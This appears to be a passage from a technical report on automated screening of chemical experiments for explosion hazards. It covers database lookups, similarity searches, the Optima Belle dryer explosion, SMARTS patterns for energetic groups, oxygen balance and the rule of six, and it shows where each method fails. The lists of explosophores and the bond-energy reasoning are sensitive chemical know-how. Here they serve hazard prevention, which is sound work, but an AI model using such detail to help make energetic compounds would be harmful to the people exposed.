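| Lookup result | What it means | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant hazard class | Someone has identified a hazard | Refuses or escalates, unless the laboratory has approved this amount and form |
| Tested, below the criteria | Some evidence of safety, for the form tested | Checks that the planned form and temperature match the test |
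| Entry without hazard data | Untested, or tested without publication | Judges the structure |
| No entry | Probably new | Judges the structure |
| Failed query | No information | Tries again, then escalates |

European registration files help separate the second row from the third. A company that leaves a hazard class blank must say whether data are lacking, are inconclusive, or are conclusive but do not meet the criteria for classification. Only the last reason is evidence of safety, so a program needs to record the reason along with the blank.

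The last row of the table matters because a dropped connection can look just like an empty record. Backup procedures can fail too. For the reagent solution with no recorded strength, ChemTriage's first stage did not finish, so the system fell back on a full review by GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrongly approved the plan.

### Borrowing the record of a similar molecule

A molecule with no record may closely resemble one that has a record, and a program can look up that neighbour instead. It breaks each molecule into small fragments, such as an atom and everything within two bonds of it, and compares the two sets. The most common measure of similarity is the Tanimoto coefficient:

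T = c / (a + b − c)

Here a and b are the numbers of distinct fragments in the two molecules, and c is the number they share. Identical sets score 1, and sets with nothing in common score 0. Two molecules with 60 fragments each that share 52 of them score 52/68, or 0.76.

This formula gives every fragment the same weight, although a few atoms can account for most of the explosion hazard. Zidovudine, an HIV medicine, has the same structure as thymidine, one of the building blocks of DNA, except that an azide replaces one hydroxyl group. If zidovudine were new and a program used thymidine's record for it, that record would contain no warning about the azide. The score is even less informative for large molecules, because the atoms around the azide contribute more shared fragments.

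Similarity scores can also hide differences in physical form. If a program strips out water along with the counter-ions, dry HOBt and its hydrate get a similarity score of exactly 1. A harmless nearest neighbour is therefore not enough to approve a molecule, although a known explosive as the nearest neighbour is a good reason to escalate it.

*MolSafeEval* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies this method on a large scale to assess molecules designed by AI systems. Its database links 83,925 compounds to their chemical groups and recorded hazards. Given a new molecule, the program retrieves the most similar compounds by Tanimoto coefficient. A language model then predicts the new molecule's hazards from its structure and the retrieved compounds' hazard records, and provides an explanation.

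To test the method, the team hid part of the database and had the program predict the missing records. They divided the compounds by scaffold, the core framework of a molecule, so that the program could not copy the answer from a compound with the same core. For physical hazards, they used 7,104 compounds and scored the overlap between predicted and recorded hazard levels, with 1 as a perfect score. The language model DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.441 alone and 0.707 with the neighbours' records. All five models improved with the records, from a range of 0.363 to 0.484 without them to a range of 0.647 to 0.707.

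Retrieval clearly helps, and asking a language model about a molecule's hazards without it would be unwise. But physical hazards under GHS also include flammability and corrosion of metals, which are far more common than explosiveness, so a program could score well on those and still miss most of the explosives. The test compounds also all had records, so they were familiar enough for someone to have classified them.

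Xu and colleagues then assessed molecules from 28 AI generators, including 1,000 from each model that designs molecules without a particular target. They report substantial hidden hazards. For some generators, the program predicted that more than 90% of the molecules would be toxic to the respiratory system. For chemical hazards, the team assigned each of 68 GHS warnings a level h from 1 to 5, and combined the levels predicted for a molecule:

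total = sum of h / (1 + h_max − h)

where h_max is the highest level among them. A molecule with warnings at levels 5 and 3 scores 5/1 + 3/3, or 6. The worst hazard counts in full and milder ones add a little. This is reasonable for ranking generators by overall hazard, but the total combines physical hazards with health and environmental ones. A poisonous molecule and an explosive one can have the same total, so a generator's average does not reveal how many of its molecules might explode.

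### The explosion at Optima Belle

Even a database entry or safety data sheet for the exact compound can mislead. One example is a December 2020 explosion in West Virginia involving sodium dichloroisocyanurate dihydrate, a chlorine-releasing disinfectant that its manufacturer, Clearon, had sold for years. CSB's *Fatal Chemical Decomposition Reaction and Explosion at Optima Belle LLC* (2023) describes the incident in detail.

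Clearon wanted to make the anhydrous form by removing the water from the dihydrate's crystals. It had previously done this by blowing hot air through the powder. This time it approached a broker, which suggested a rotating dryer and proposed a company called Optima Belle. Optima Belle had a steam-jacketed dryer made of a corrosion-resistant nickel alloy. None of the companies had dried the compound this way before, and they did not try it on a small scale first. The first batch contained about 8,820 pounds (four tonnes) and filled about nine-tenths of the vessel.

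Clearon's safety data sheet gave a decomposition temperature of 240 to 250 °C. Optima Belle planned to heat the powder to 120 °C and limited the steam so that the contents could not get hotter than about 130 °C. Its technical lead believed that this left a wide margin. Clearon also supplied a report on decomposition studies, but the studies were of the anhydrous form. After reading it, Optima Belle replied that it could stay in the safe range with a few adjustments, in effect relying on data for a very closely related substance.

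Better information existed. A previous owner of Clearon's business had tested how the dihydrate decomposes in the 1970s and 1980s. In the 1990s, industry studies estimated the dihydrate's self-accelerating decomposition temperature at 45 to 65 °C. This is the lowest temperature at which a packaged substance can undergo runaway decomposition.

Workers loaded the dryer at about 10 a.m. on December 8. The powder warmed more slowly than they expected, and at about 5 p.m. they stopped to drain water from the steam jacket. They resumed heating an hour later. At 7:30 p.m. a sample of the white powder contained dark specks. Optima Belle and Clearon suspected that two stainless steel valves had corroded, and at 8:13 p.m. the workers shut off the steam and stopped the rotation to inspect the valves. They found a black, tarry substance on them and noticed a strong smell of chlorine.

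The temperature kept rising with the steam off and reached 77 °C at 8:37 p.m. By then, the CSB concluded, the powder was probably decomposing fast enough to cause a runaway reaction. At about 9:20 p.m. the liquid that cleaned the exhaust gases became less alkaline, probably because chlorine was coming out of the dryer. The workers saw this as a threat to the plant's environmental permit and began adding caustic soda by hand. At about 9:30 p.m. the two companies agreed to stop for the night, cool the dryer and investigate the specks in the morning.

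About ten minutes later, before the dryer could start turning again, its temperature and pressure rose sharply. The last recorded temperature was 108 °C. The dryer exploded and killed an employee, John Mark Gillenwater II. Fragments landed almost half a mile away, and some broke a methanol pipe, starting a fire. Residents within two miles had to stay indoors for more than four hours. Optima Belle estimated its property damage at $33.1 million.

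In tests after the explosion, the dihydrate began to heat itself at 81.9 °C in a closed container, about 160 degrees below the temperature on the data sheet. Conditions in the dryer had been similar for part of the evening. With the vacuum off and the vessel still, any water the crystals released would have stayed in contact with the powder.

A filter that compared the planned 130 °C with the 240 °C on the data sheet would have approved the batch. Checking GHS classes might not have stopped the batch either, since none of the parties had treated the compound as a potential explosive. The US National Fire Protection Association puts the dihydrate in Class 1, its mildest class of oxidisers. To avoid the same mistake, a filter has to store each decomposition temperature with the exact form of the compound, the test and the type of container. If sources disagree, it should use the lowest temperature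 until a qualified person has explained the difference. This rule would have blocked a plan to heat the powder to 120 °C, because the published estimate was 45 °C.

The CSB recommended that Clearon add the heat of decomposition to its data sheet and explain why the temperatures differed. It also recommended that the federal workplace safety agency consider adding more screening methods to its website, including the OREOS hazard score.

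Optima Belle had consulted PubChem before the accident. According to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary*, the entry lacked enough information to show that the dihydrate could decompose dangerously. In July 2023, the CSB asked PubChem's operators to correct this, and by November they had added the decomposition data, the explosion hazard and the accident report. The correction came almost three years after the explosion, and filters that use an older copy of the entry still lack it.

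## Finding energetic groups in the structure

The disinfectant that exploded at Optima Belle has two chlorine atoms bound to nitrogen. Bonds between nitrogen and a halogen (fluorine, chlorine, bromine or iodine) are among the warning signs in the United Nations' *Manual of Tests and Criteria* (2019), which regulators use to classify dangerous goods. A program that searched the structure for these signs would have flagged the compound even if it had no hazard record, and it can also flag molecules that nobody has made.

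### Why some bonds store energy

Breaking a weak bond takes less energy than forming a stronger one releases. A single bond between two carbons takes about 350 kilojoules per mole to break, but nitrogen–oxygen and nitrogen–chlorine bonds take only about 200, nitrogen–nitrogen bonds 160 and oxygen–oxygen bonds 146. The usual products of decomposition have much stronger bonds: about 945 for the triple bond in nitrogen gas, 800 for each carbon–oxygen bond in carbon dioxide and 460 for each oxygen–hydrogen bond in water.

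Hydrogen peroxide makes a simple example. Two molecules decompose into two of water and one of oxygen gas:

2 H₂O₂ → 2 H₂O + O₂

Both sides have four oxygen–hydrogen bonds, so these cancel. The reaction breaks two oxygen–oxygen single bonds and forms one double bond, worth 498 kilojoules:

heat released = 498 − 2 × 146 = 206 kJ

That is 103 kilojoules per mole of peroxide, or about 3,000 J/g, within about 5% of the measured value.

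Nitrogen gas is so stable because its triple bond is about twice as strong as three nitrogen–nitrogen single bonds combined. Groups with several nitrogens in a row, such as azides, can therefore release a lot of energy by forming nitrogen gas. A carbon–carbon triple bond, however, is weaker than three carbon–carbon single bonds combined (about 840 versus 1,050 kJ/mol), so acetylenes, which contain this triple bond, store energy even though the bond itself is hard to break.

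Rings can store energy too. In an epoxide, two carbons and an oxygen form a triangle, which squeezes the angles between their bonds from the usual 110 degrees or so to about 60. Opening the ring releases roughly 114 kilojoules per mole. For ethylene oxide, a small molecule that hospitals use as a sterilising gas, that is about 2,600 J/g.

### The main families

The United Nations manual sorts its warning signs by type of bond. The last column below adds a familiar compound from each family.

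| Structural feature | Examples in the manual | A familiar compound |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon–carbon unsaturation | Acetylenes, acetylides, 1,2-dienes | Terbinafine, an antifungal |
| Carbon–metal, nitrogen–metal | Grignard reagents, organolithium compounds | Butyllithium, a laboratory base |
| Adjacent nitrogens | Azides, aliphatic azo compounds, diazonium salts, hydrazines, sulfonylhydrazides | Hydralazine, a blood-pressure medicine |
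| Adjacent oxygens | Peroxides, ozonides | Artemisinin, a malaria medicine |
| Nitrogen–oxygen | Hydroxylamines, nitrates, nitro and nitroso compounds, N-oxides, 1,2-oxazoles | Metronidazole, an antibiotic |
| Nitrogen–halogen | Chloramines, fluoroamines | Chloramine-T, a disinfectant |
| Oxygen–halogen | Chlorates, perchlorates, iodosyl compounds | Potassium perchlorate, a thyroid medicine |

A second table in the manual covers self-reactive substances. It adds epoxides, phosphites, sulfonyl halides and olefins, the carbon–carbon double bonds found in many organic compounds. It also lists pairs of groups that can react with each other, such as an amine and a nitrile in the same molecule.

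*Screening Protocol to Identify Potentially Explosive Compounds in Early Stage Development* (Tickner, Gillespie and Hoyle, 2015) describes a longer list used by the drug company AstraZeneca. The list includes several groups that are not in the main United Nations table, such as tetrazoles (rings of four nitrogens and one carbon), triazenes (three nitrogens in a row), oximes and compounds with a nitrogen–sulfur bond. The manual's heading "contiguous nitrogen atoms" arguably covers tetrazoles and triazenes, but a programmer who copied only the examples would miss both.

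### Groups that matter beside an explosophore

AstraZeneca's second list contains groups that do not make a molecule explosive by themselves but make a molecule with an explosophore more likely to be explosive. They include strained rings, isocyanates, sulfoxides, sulfonyl chlorides, acid chlorides, hydrazides, xanthates, phosphites, vinyl ethers and some unsaturated aldehydes and nitriles. Epoxides and acetylenes appear on both lists, so a programmer has to decide whether either should raise an alert by itself.

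Some of the company's test results support the second list. In one test, technicians heat a sample in a closed tube and time how long the pressure takes to rise from 200 to 400 pounds per square inch. Less than 100 milliseconds is a positive result. In the Koenen test, they heat a steel tube with a small hole in its lid, and the result is positive if the tube explodes with a hole at least 2 millimetres wide. Each compound below has one nitro group on an aromatic ring:

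| Compound | Group on the second list | Pressure rise (milliseconds) | Koenen test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-Fluoro-3-nitrotoluene | None | 4,555 | Negative |
| 2-Chloro-5-nitrobenzoic acid | None | 5,400 | Negative |
| 2-Methyl-4-nitroindole | None | 68 | Positive |
| 4-Methyl-3-nitrobenzonitrile | Nitrile, arguably | 26 | Negative |
| 4-Nitrobenzenesulfonyl chloride | Sulfonyl chloride | 85 | Negative |
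| 3-Nitrobenzenesulfonyl chloride | Sulfonyl chloride | 44 | Positive |
| Glycidyl nosylate | Epoxide | 32 | Positive |

The pressure rose quickly for every compound with a group on the second list, and slowly for two of the three compounds without one. The exception, 2-methyl-4-nitroindole, tested positive both times. These are a few results that Tickner and colleagues selected, so they can't show how often the second list is right.

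The two sulfonyl chlorides are harder to filter correctly. They contain the same atoms and groups and differ only in where the nitro group sits on the ring, yet one passed the Koenen test and the other failed. A filter that only lists groups would treat them alike.

### How software finds a group

Chemistry software stores a molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines between them. To find a group, the program searches this graph for a smaller one that represents the group. Chemists write the smaller graph in SMARTS, a notation that resembles SMILES but describes patterns instead of whole molecules.

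PHOENIX's *Hazard Evaluation* describes an open program that does this as part of a wider hazard rating. The program imitates CHETAH, a much older program that estimates heats of decomposition from molecular fragments. PHOENIX's *Functional Group Detection* lists the patterns, including this one for a nitro group:

`[N+](=O)[O-]`

It describes a positively charged nitrogen with a double bond to one oxygen and a single bond to another, negatively charged oxygen. Take 4-fluoro-3-nitrotoluene, whose SMILES string is

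`Cc1ccc(F)c([N+](=O)[O-])c1`

The molecule has 11 atoms, not counting hydrogens. The program first looks for a positively charged nitrogen and finds one. It then checks that atom's three neighbours, a ring carbon and two oxygens, for an oxygen on a double bond. It finds one and checks the remaining neighbours for a negatively charged oxygen on a single bond. Every atom in the pattern is now matched, so the program reports one match and the three atoms involved. If a step had failed, the program would have gone back and tried another neighbour, then another starting atom, until none were left.

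The search itself is reliable and fast. Most errors come from the way someone has written the pattern or drawn the molecule.

### Counting one group several times

PHOENIX's documented patterns flag the single nitro group in 4-fluoro-3-nitrotoluene three times, as a nitro group, as a nitro group on an aromatic ring, and as an N-oxide. The N-oxide alert appears because its pattern fits any positively charged nitrogen with three neighbours, one of them a negatively charged oxygen.

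Three alerts for one group do no harm if the filter only checks whether a group is present, but they can cause errors if it compares the number of groups with the number of carbons, as the rule of six does. The molecule's seven carbons are enough for one group but not for three. Daylight's *SMARTS Examples*, a reference collection of patterns, avoids the overlap by excluding nitro groups from its N-oxide pattern. More generally, a filter can search for the most specific patterns first and count each atom towards only one group.

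Other software makes the opposite error and ignores repeated groups. *SpecX* (2026), a benchmark for interpreting spectra, uses 37 SMARTS patterns and records each group only as present or absent. This is reasonable for labelling spectra, but a hazard filter using this method would not distinguish a compound with one nitro group from a compound with two.

### Several drawings of the same molecule

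A chemist can draw a nitro group with charges, as above, or with two double bonds and no charges. Both drawings represent the same group, but a pattern for one will not match the other unless the software converts it first. The usual sign of this fault is a compound that raises an alert when its structure comes from one supplier's file but not when it comes from another's. Daylight's nitro pattern matches both drawings.

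Azides show a less obvious version of the problem. PHOENIX's documented azide pattern has two negative charges. That matches the azide ion in sodium azide, but the azide group in an organic molecule such as zidovudine, the HIV medicine, has only one negative charge. Zidovudine still raises an alert because the pattern for azo groups (two nitrogens joined by a double bond) matches part of the azide. If the azide is drawn another common way, the pattern for diazonium salts matches instead. Either way, the alert is labelled with the wrong group, which matters if the filter has a special rule for azides. AstraZeneca, for example, recommends limiting the quantity of any azide until further tests are done.

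*Chemoinformatics-based enumeration of chemical libraries*, a tutorial, gives an azide pattern that matches each nitrogen by its number of neighbours, regardless of charge. The pattern requires two double bonds, so it misses azides drawn with a triple bond. Daylight's pattern lists both the double-bond and triple-bond drawings.

Aromatic rings cause a more serious failure. In SMARTS, a capital N matches only nitrogen outside an aromatic ring. The three adjacent nitrogens in HOBt, the helper in the amide coupling, are in an aromatic ring, so none of PHOENIX's documented patterns matches it. Yet when Tickner and colleagues tested HOBt hydrate, the pressure rise took less than 4 milliseconds, and the compound also failed the Koenen test. A pattern for three adjacent nitrogens of any kind would catch HOBt, but it would also flag rufinamide, the epilepsy medicine that the Chemputer made, which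 has three adjacent nitrogens in a ring too.

Some molecules also switch readily between forms called tautomers, usually by moving a hydrogen from one atom to another. In tetrazole, the hydrogen can sit on either of two kinds of nitrogen. The 1H form is more common in solution and the 2H form is more stable as a gas, according to *The Role of Five-Membered Heterocycles in the Molecular Structure of Antibacterial Drugs*. A search pattern that fixes the hydrogen's position will find only one of these forms, while a pattern for the ring alone will find both.

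Moving a hydrogen can also turn one listed group into another. Many nitroso compounds rearrange into oximes, which AstraZeneca lists but PHOENIX does not. The filter should therefore generate the likely tautomers of each molecule and search them all.

### Salts and metals

A SMILES string separates the ions of a salt with a dot. If software strips the counter-ion, any alert for that ion is lost, such as the nitrate alert for the antifungal miconazole nitrate. A filter can detect this fault by searching the structure before and after stripping and comparing the results.

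Keeping both ions isn't always enough, because some patterns match a group only in its bonded form. PHOENIX's peroxide pattern requires each oxygen to have two neighbours, but each oxygen in a peroxide ion has only one. Daylight's peroxide pattern matches the ions too. The hazard can also depend on which ions are combined. The United Nations manual lists organic salts of oxidising acids as a warning sign, so the filter has to look for an organic ion and an oxidising ion in the same entry. A single SMARTS pattern can do this because it can also contain a dot.

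Metal compounds are hard to match because chemists can draw the same one as separate ions, with an ordinary bond to the metal, or with a dative bond, in which one atom supplies both electrons. PHOENIX's acetylide pattern, for example, requires a negatively charged carbon with two neighbours. In an acetylide ion that carbon has only one neighbour, and in a drawing with a bond to the metal it usually has no charge, so the pattern misses both. The software also rejects some metal structures because they break its rules about how many bonds an atom can have. The filter must record a rejected structure as a failed check, as it does a failed database query.

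A laboratory can catch most of these faults by keeping a set of well-known compounds, each drawn in several ways, and running the filter on all of them whenever someone changes a pattern.

### Groups on no list

A missing pattern is harder to notice because the filter raises no alert. PHOENIX's documented list has no pattern for nitrogen–halogen bonds, so it would have missed the disinfectant at Optima Belle.

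Published lists have gaps too. Deoxo-Fluor, a reagent for adding fluorine to molecules, contains no group from either United Nations table, but Tickner and colleagues found that it failed both the pressure test and the Koenen test. AstraZeneca's list covers it as a nitrogen–sulfur compound. However, a search for AstraZeneca's explosophores would miss DMSO, which has a known explosion hazard, because sulfoxides are only on the company's second list.

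The lists have gaps partly because they depend on experience. Somebody has to make a compound containing the group, have an accident or an alarming test result, and report it. An editor then has to add the group to a list, and a programmer has to write a pattern to match it. None of this may have happened yet for a group that chemists have only just begun to use.

The United Nations list is especially slow to change. *Screening procedures for reactive chemicals according to the UN Manual of Tests* (Mak and de Jong, 2025) traces it to an old edition of *Bretherick's Handbook of Reactive Chemical Hazards*, a standard reference on dangerous reactions. CEFIC, the European chemical industry's trade association, presented the proposed appendix in December 1996 (United Nations, 1997). Mak and de Jong say that the screening procedures have remained largely unchanged since their introduction, apart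 from editorial changes. United States workplace rules (OSHA's *Appendix B*) and the European Union's classification rules refer to the same table of groups, so its gaps affect both.

Mak and de Jong note that the full Bretherick list includes nearly every chemical structure with some energy in it. A filter that used the full list would miss fewer hazardous molecules but flag far more harmless ones.

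### Flagged groups in approved medicines

Even a correct match is weak evidence of danger. Mak and de Jong describe a molecule with 16 carbons and one nitro group that they say will "most certainly not have explosive properties". A regulator still insisted on full explosives testing, against an independent expert's advice, at an avoidable cost of about €12,000. The United Nations procedure lets a company skip the explosives tests if a molecule has no listed group. People often misread this as a rule that every molecule with a listed group needs testing.

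A filter that rejected every molecule with a nitro group would block some approved medicines. Mao, Ni and colleagues (2016), in *Chemical Structure-Related Drug-Like Criteria of Global Approved Drugs*, counted common groups in 6,891 medicines. They found one nitro group in 2.0% and two in 0.1%, or about 145 medicines in all. Among the 905 medicines for infections, 5.9% had one or two nitro groups.

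The share of medicines with any listed group must be higher, because Mao and colleagues did not count azides, peroxides, tetrazoles, N-oxides, epoxides or acetylenes. They also recorded salts as the corresponding free acids or bases, so a nitrate or perchlorate counter-ion would not have shown up. Their collection came from a 2007 publication, so it leaves out newer medicines.

Several medicines contain these other groups. Losartan, a widely used blood-pressure medicine, contains a tetrazole, and minoxidil, a treatment for hair loss, is an N-oxide. *Medicinal Chemistry of Drugs with N-Oxide Functionalities* (Kobus, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) reports that medical uses of N-oxides are growing rapidly. *What Do Oral Drugs Really Look Like?*, a review of recently approved medicines, found three with acetylenes and three with nitrogen–oxygen bonds. A review of European approvals from 2014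 to 2023 found one epoxide, in the cancer medicine carfilzomib, and five medicines with azetidines, which are strained four-membered rings on AstraZeneca's second list.

Carfilzomib also shows that ring strain contributes less energy per gram in a larger molecule. Its epoxide has roughly the same strain energy as ethylene oxide, but the molecule is 16 times as heavy, so the strain contributes only about 160 J/g, compared with 2,600 J/g in ethylene oxide.

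However, approved medicines are not a representative sample of new molecules. Companies would often have dropped or changed a drug candidate they found to be explosive, so approved medicines make the listed groups look safer than they are. Approval also does not prove that a compound is stable. The angina medicine glyceryl trinitrate is the explosive nitroglycerin, which manufacturers dilute heavily to make it safe to handle.

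## Oxygen balance, the rule of six and the azide ratio

Carfilzomib's epoxide adds little energy per gram because the rest of the molecule is so heavy. Chemists apply similar reasoning to other energetic groups with three rules of thumb, which need only a molecular formula and a count of the groups. Oxygen balance compares a molecule's oxygen with the amount needed to burn it completely. The rule of six counts carbons per energetic group, and the azide ratio compares the number of carbon and oxygen atoms with the number of nitrogen atoms. A program can calculate all three almost instantly for a molecule that nobody has made, so a programmer may be tempted to use them to decide whether an experiment goes ahead.

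### Oxygen balance

A compound of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, CxHyOz, burns completely like this:

CxHyOz + (x + y/4 − z/2) O₂ → x CO₂ + (y/2) H₂O

A mole of oxygen gas weighs 32 grams, so the extra oxygen weighs 32(x + y/4 − z/2) grams, or 16(2x + y/2 − z). Dividing by the molar mass M, multiplying by 100 and adding a minus sign to mark a shortfall gives the usual formula:

oxygen balance = −1600 (2x + y/2 − z) / M

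The formula assumes that nitrogen leaves as nitrogen gas and uses no oxygen, so nitrogen affects the result only through M. For TNT, C₇H₅N₃O₆, the sum is

−1600 × (14 + 2.5 − 6) / 227 = −74

In other words, 100 grams of TNT would need another 74 grams of oxygen to burn completely.

Sources differ on how to count halogens in the oxygen balance. Tsang and Domalski (1974), in *An Appraisal of Methods for Estimating Self-Reaction Hazards*, a study for the US Department of Transportation, assumed that each chlorine or bromine atom leaves with one hydrogen, so fewer hydrogens need oxygen. HEL Group's *Literature reviews*, a guide from a company that makes calorimeters, omits chlorine. A laboratory should use one version throughout so that its scores are comparable.

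Tsang and Domalski trace the idea to a 1949 paper by Lothrop and Handrick, who compared the structures of organic explosives with their performance. Within families such as nitrates and aromatic nitro compounds, they found that oxygen balance correlated with the heat released. This makes sense because a molecule with more oxygen can burn more of its own carbon and hydrogen. But their comparison covered only explosives, so it doesn't show whether oxygen balance can distinguish explosives from other molecules, as a filter must.

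Safety screening uses two main cut-offs. The United Nations procedure lets a company skip the explosives tests if the compound's explosophores contain oxygen and its balance is more negative than −200. HEL Group adds that most detonating explosives score closer to zero than −100. Some familiar compounds show how little the number means by itself:

| Compound | Formula | Oxygen balance | Behaviour |
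|---|---|---|---|
| Glyceryl trinitrate | C₃H₅N₃O₉ | +3.5 | Explosive |
| Water | H₂O | 0 | Harmless |
| Formic acid | CH₂O₂ | −35 | Not an explosive |
| TNT | C₇H₅N₃O₆ | −74 | Explosive |
| Glucose | C₆H₁₂O₆ | −107 | Not an explosive |
| Methanol | CH₄O | −150 | Flammable, not an explosive |
| Aspirin | C₉H₈O₄ | −160 | Not an explosive |
| Octane | C₈H₁₈ | −350 | Flammable, not an explosive |

The oxygen balance formula counts all oxygen atoms alike, whatever they are bonded to. Oxygen in a nitro group is bonded to nitrogen and releases a lot of energy when it moves to carbon or hydrogen. Water has a perfect oxygen balance, but its oxygen is already bonded to hydrogen and can release no more energy this way. The balance is also misleading for methanol, though less so, because its one oxygen is already bonded to carbon and hydrogen. HEL Group therefore restricts the calculation to molecules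 with strongly oxidising groups, such as nitro groups, chlorates and peroxides, and uses methanol to show why the restriction is needed. A filter has to search for explosophores first and calculate the balance only if it finds one that contains oxygen.

### Problems with oxygen balance as a safety test

Restricting the formula to molecules with the right groups removes some absurd results, but not all. Ethyl acetate (C₄H₈O₂), a common solvent, ethylene oxide (C₂H₄O) and tert-butylperoxy isopropyl carbonate (C₈H₁₆O₄), a commercial peroxide, all contain carbon, hydrogen and oxygen in the ratio 2:4:1, so they have the same oxygen balance of −181.6. Yet ethylene oxide has a strained ring, and Tickner and colleagues found that the peroxide, diluted with about 25% mineral oil, tested positive in both the Koenen test and the closed-tube pressure test (the Carius tube test). These compounds differ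 in how their atoms are connected, which no formula based on atom counts accounts for.

Another peroxide shows that the −200 exemption can fail too. For tert-butyl peroxybenzoate, C₁₁H₁₄O₃, the balance is

−1600 × (22 + 7 − 3) / 194 = −214

It meets both conditions for skipping the tests because its explosophore contains oxygen and its oxygen balance is below −200. Yet it exploded in the Koenen test when the lid had a hole of 3.5 to 4 millimetres, well above the 2 millimetres that count as positive. Regulators classify organic peroxides separately, which limits the damage from this mistake in transport. A filter that used the −200 cut-off without the rest of the regulations would lack this protection.

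A worse programming mistake would be to exempt AIBN, a polymerisation reagent that releases nitrogen, by testing only its oxygen balance. AIBN also scores −214, but it contains no oxygen, so its balance does not reflect the hazard of its azo group and the exemption does not apply. It tested positive in AstraZeneca's Carius tube and Koenen tests, though not in the time/pressure test, which ignites a confined sample.

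In *The Oxygen Balance for Thermal Hazards Assessment* (1995), Shanley and Melhem examined whether oxygen balance works as a screen. They explain that it might be expected to because most explosives contain both an oxidant and a fuel, and a balanced explosive has just enough oxidant to burn the fuel. But their list of self-reactive substances also includes azides and diazo compounds, which can release energy by forming nitrogen gas, without burning anything. Tickner and colleagues cite the paper when they warn that the −200 test "has limitations". Melhem and Shanley's *On the Estimation of Hazard Potential for Chemical Substances* (1996) critically reviews oxygen balance alongside CHETAH and describes work on "more powerful screening systems".

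Twenty years earlier, Tsang and Domalski had compared oxygen balance with measurements of how easily known explosives go off when struck or heated. They found only a weak relationship and suspected it might be accidental. Judged by its oxygen balance, the solvent nitromethane should be more sensitive than some explosives that are much easier to set off. The strength of the weakest bond in the molecule tracked sensitivity better, as one would expect if the first bond to break controls the rate of decomposition. They suggested that oxygen balance might still matter because a molecule with a lot of spare carbon and hydrogen may break down into unsaturated fragments that interrupt the decomposition. They recommended that transport rules rely on functional groups instead of the prediction schemes of the time.

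### The rule of six

The rule of six drops the chemistry of combustion and treats the rest of the molecule as ballast. Stanford University asks for six carbons, "or other atoms of about the same size", per energetic group, such as an azide, diazo or nitro group. As a formula, this is

number of carbons / number of energetic groups ≥ 6

Extra carbon dilutes the energetic groups within a molecule. If each of n groups releases E joules per mole, the heat per gram is about nE/M, where M is the molar mass, so adding carbon lowers it. The extra atoms also absorb some of the heat. University of Pittsburgh guidance warns that the effects of energetic groups add up, so the count must include every such group, not just the azides. Nitrotoluene passes the rule of six because it has seven carbons for its one nitro group, but dinitrotoluene fails because it has only 3.5 carbons per group.

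Six carbons do not dilute a nitro group's energy much. A nitro group on a benzene ring releases very roughly 300 kilojoules per mole when the compound decomposes. Nitrobenzene, the smallest such compound that passes, weighs 123 grams per mole, which gives about 2,400 J/g. If none of that heat escaped, it would warm the compound by more than a thousand degrees. Passing the rule therefore means, at best, that a compound is unlikely to explode during ordinary handling, not that it stores little energy.

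Stanford says that a compound that meets the rule should be "relatively safe", given appropriate controls and procedures. The University of Illinois, in guidance updated in May 2026, asks whether all compounds in an experiment obey the rule and says that enough carbon should "render the compound safe". Both universities cite Kolb, Finn and Sharpless's *Click Chemistry* (2001), which promoted a small set of reliable reactions for joining molecules. The Illinois wording omits Stanford's qualifications, which are even easier to lose when somebody turns the rule into code.

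Stanford's phrase about atoms of the same size could include oxygen, nitrogen or fluorine but does not name them, so the code also has to specify which atoms count. Counting only carbons is the simplest consistent choice, provided that the search counts each energetic group once.

### Two nitro compounds in the wrong order

Two compounds from AstraZeneca's tests can be used to check oxygen balance and the rule of six. Each has one nitro group on an aromatic ring, so a search for explosophores would give them the same alert. A filter might then use either rule to judge which compound is more hazardous.

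2-Methyl-4-nitroindole is C₉H₈N₂O₂, and its balance is

−1600 × (18 + 4 − 2) / 176 = −182

4-Fluoro-3-nitrotoluene is C₇H₆FNO₂. If its fluorine leaves with one hydrogen, five hydrogens still need oxygen:

−1600 × (14 + 2.5 − 2) / 155 = −150

Ignoring the fluorine would give −155, which does not change the order.

| | 2-Methyl-4-nitroindole | 4-Fluoro-3-nitrotoluene |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen balance | −182 | −150 |
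| Carbons per nitro group | 9 | 7 |
| Carius tube: time for pressure to rise | 68 milliseconds, positive | 4,555 milliseconds, negative |
| Koenen test | Positive | Negative |
| Time/pressure test | Negative | Negative |

The nitroindole was more hazardous than the nitrotoluene in tests. The pressure rose 67 times as fast for the nitroindole, and only the nitroindole exploded in the Koenen test. Yet both compounds pass the rule of six, and the nitrotoluene would be the more hazardous one judging by either oxygen balance or the number of carbons. In CHETAH's bands for oxygen balance, anything more negative than −160 is low hazard, so the nitroindole would be rated low and the nitrotoluene medium.

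AstraZeneca's stricter rule for nitro compounds also gets the pair wrong. The company puts a compound in its lower-risk category if it has at least eight carbons, a single nitro group and no other high-energy group. The nitroindole qualifies because it has nine carbons, but the nitrotoluene has only seven and is therefore classed as higher-risk.

The rules are partly defensible here. Tickner and colleagues use this nitroindole as an example of a "lower risk" compound, one that may still test positive when heated strongly in a closed space without solvent, but is unlikely to be sensitive to shock or to endanger anyone in controlled, small-scale work. The time/pressure test was negative for both. Melhem and Shanley likewise say that computational methods are most useful for predicting how substances behave when unconfined. So a chemist who relies on the rule of six when weighing out a few milligrams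 of nitroindole is probably safe. But a robot that heats the dry solid in a sealed vial recreates two of the conditions in which the compound failed, and the rule does not account for this.

Moisture also affects the test result. When the nitroindole contained 4% water, its pressure took 1,436 milliseconds to rise instead of 68, which changed the result from positive to negative. Part of that change may be misleading, since Tickner and colleagues warn that a wet sample can pass this test when it should not. Either way, a rule based on the molecular formula gives the damp and dry powders the same score.

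### Evidence for the rule of six

Large universities use the rule of six daily, but no study appears to have measured how often it is right. Stanford and Illinois give the rule without test results, and their shared source is a paper about useful reactions, not explosions. The rule may well sum up decades of bench experience, but nobody seems to have published how many compounds that experience covered or how many exceptions it included.

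Tickner and colleagues' table allows a rough check of the rule, since it gives Koenen results for 17 compounds whose energetic groups are easy to count. Thirteen of these pass the rule, with at least six carbons per group, and nine of the 13 tested positive. Two of the four that fail it also tested positive, so on these figures passing the rule offers no reassurance.

The compounds that passed the rule and then failed the test include the common laboratory reagents benzoyl peroxide, AIBN, HOBt hydrate (a coupling additive), and 3-nitrobenzenesulfonyl chloride. Three of the nine are peroxides. The rule may have been written mainly for azides and nitro compounds, though Stanford's "etc." could include peroxides, and Pittsburgh's list of groups to count explicitly includes them.

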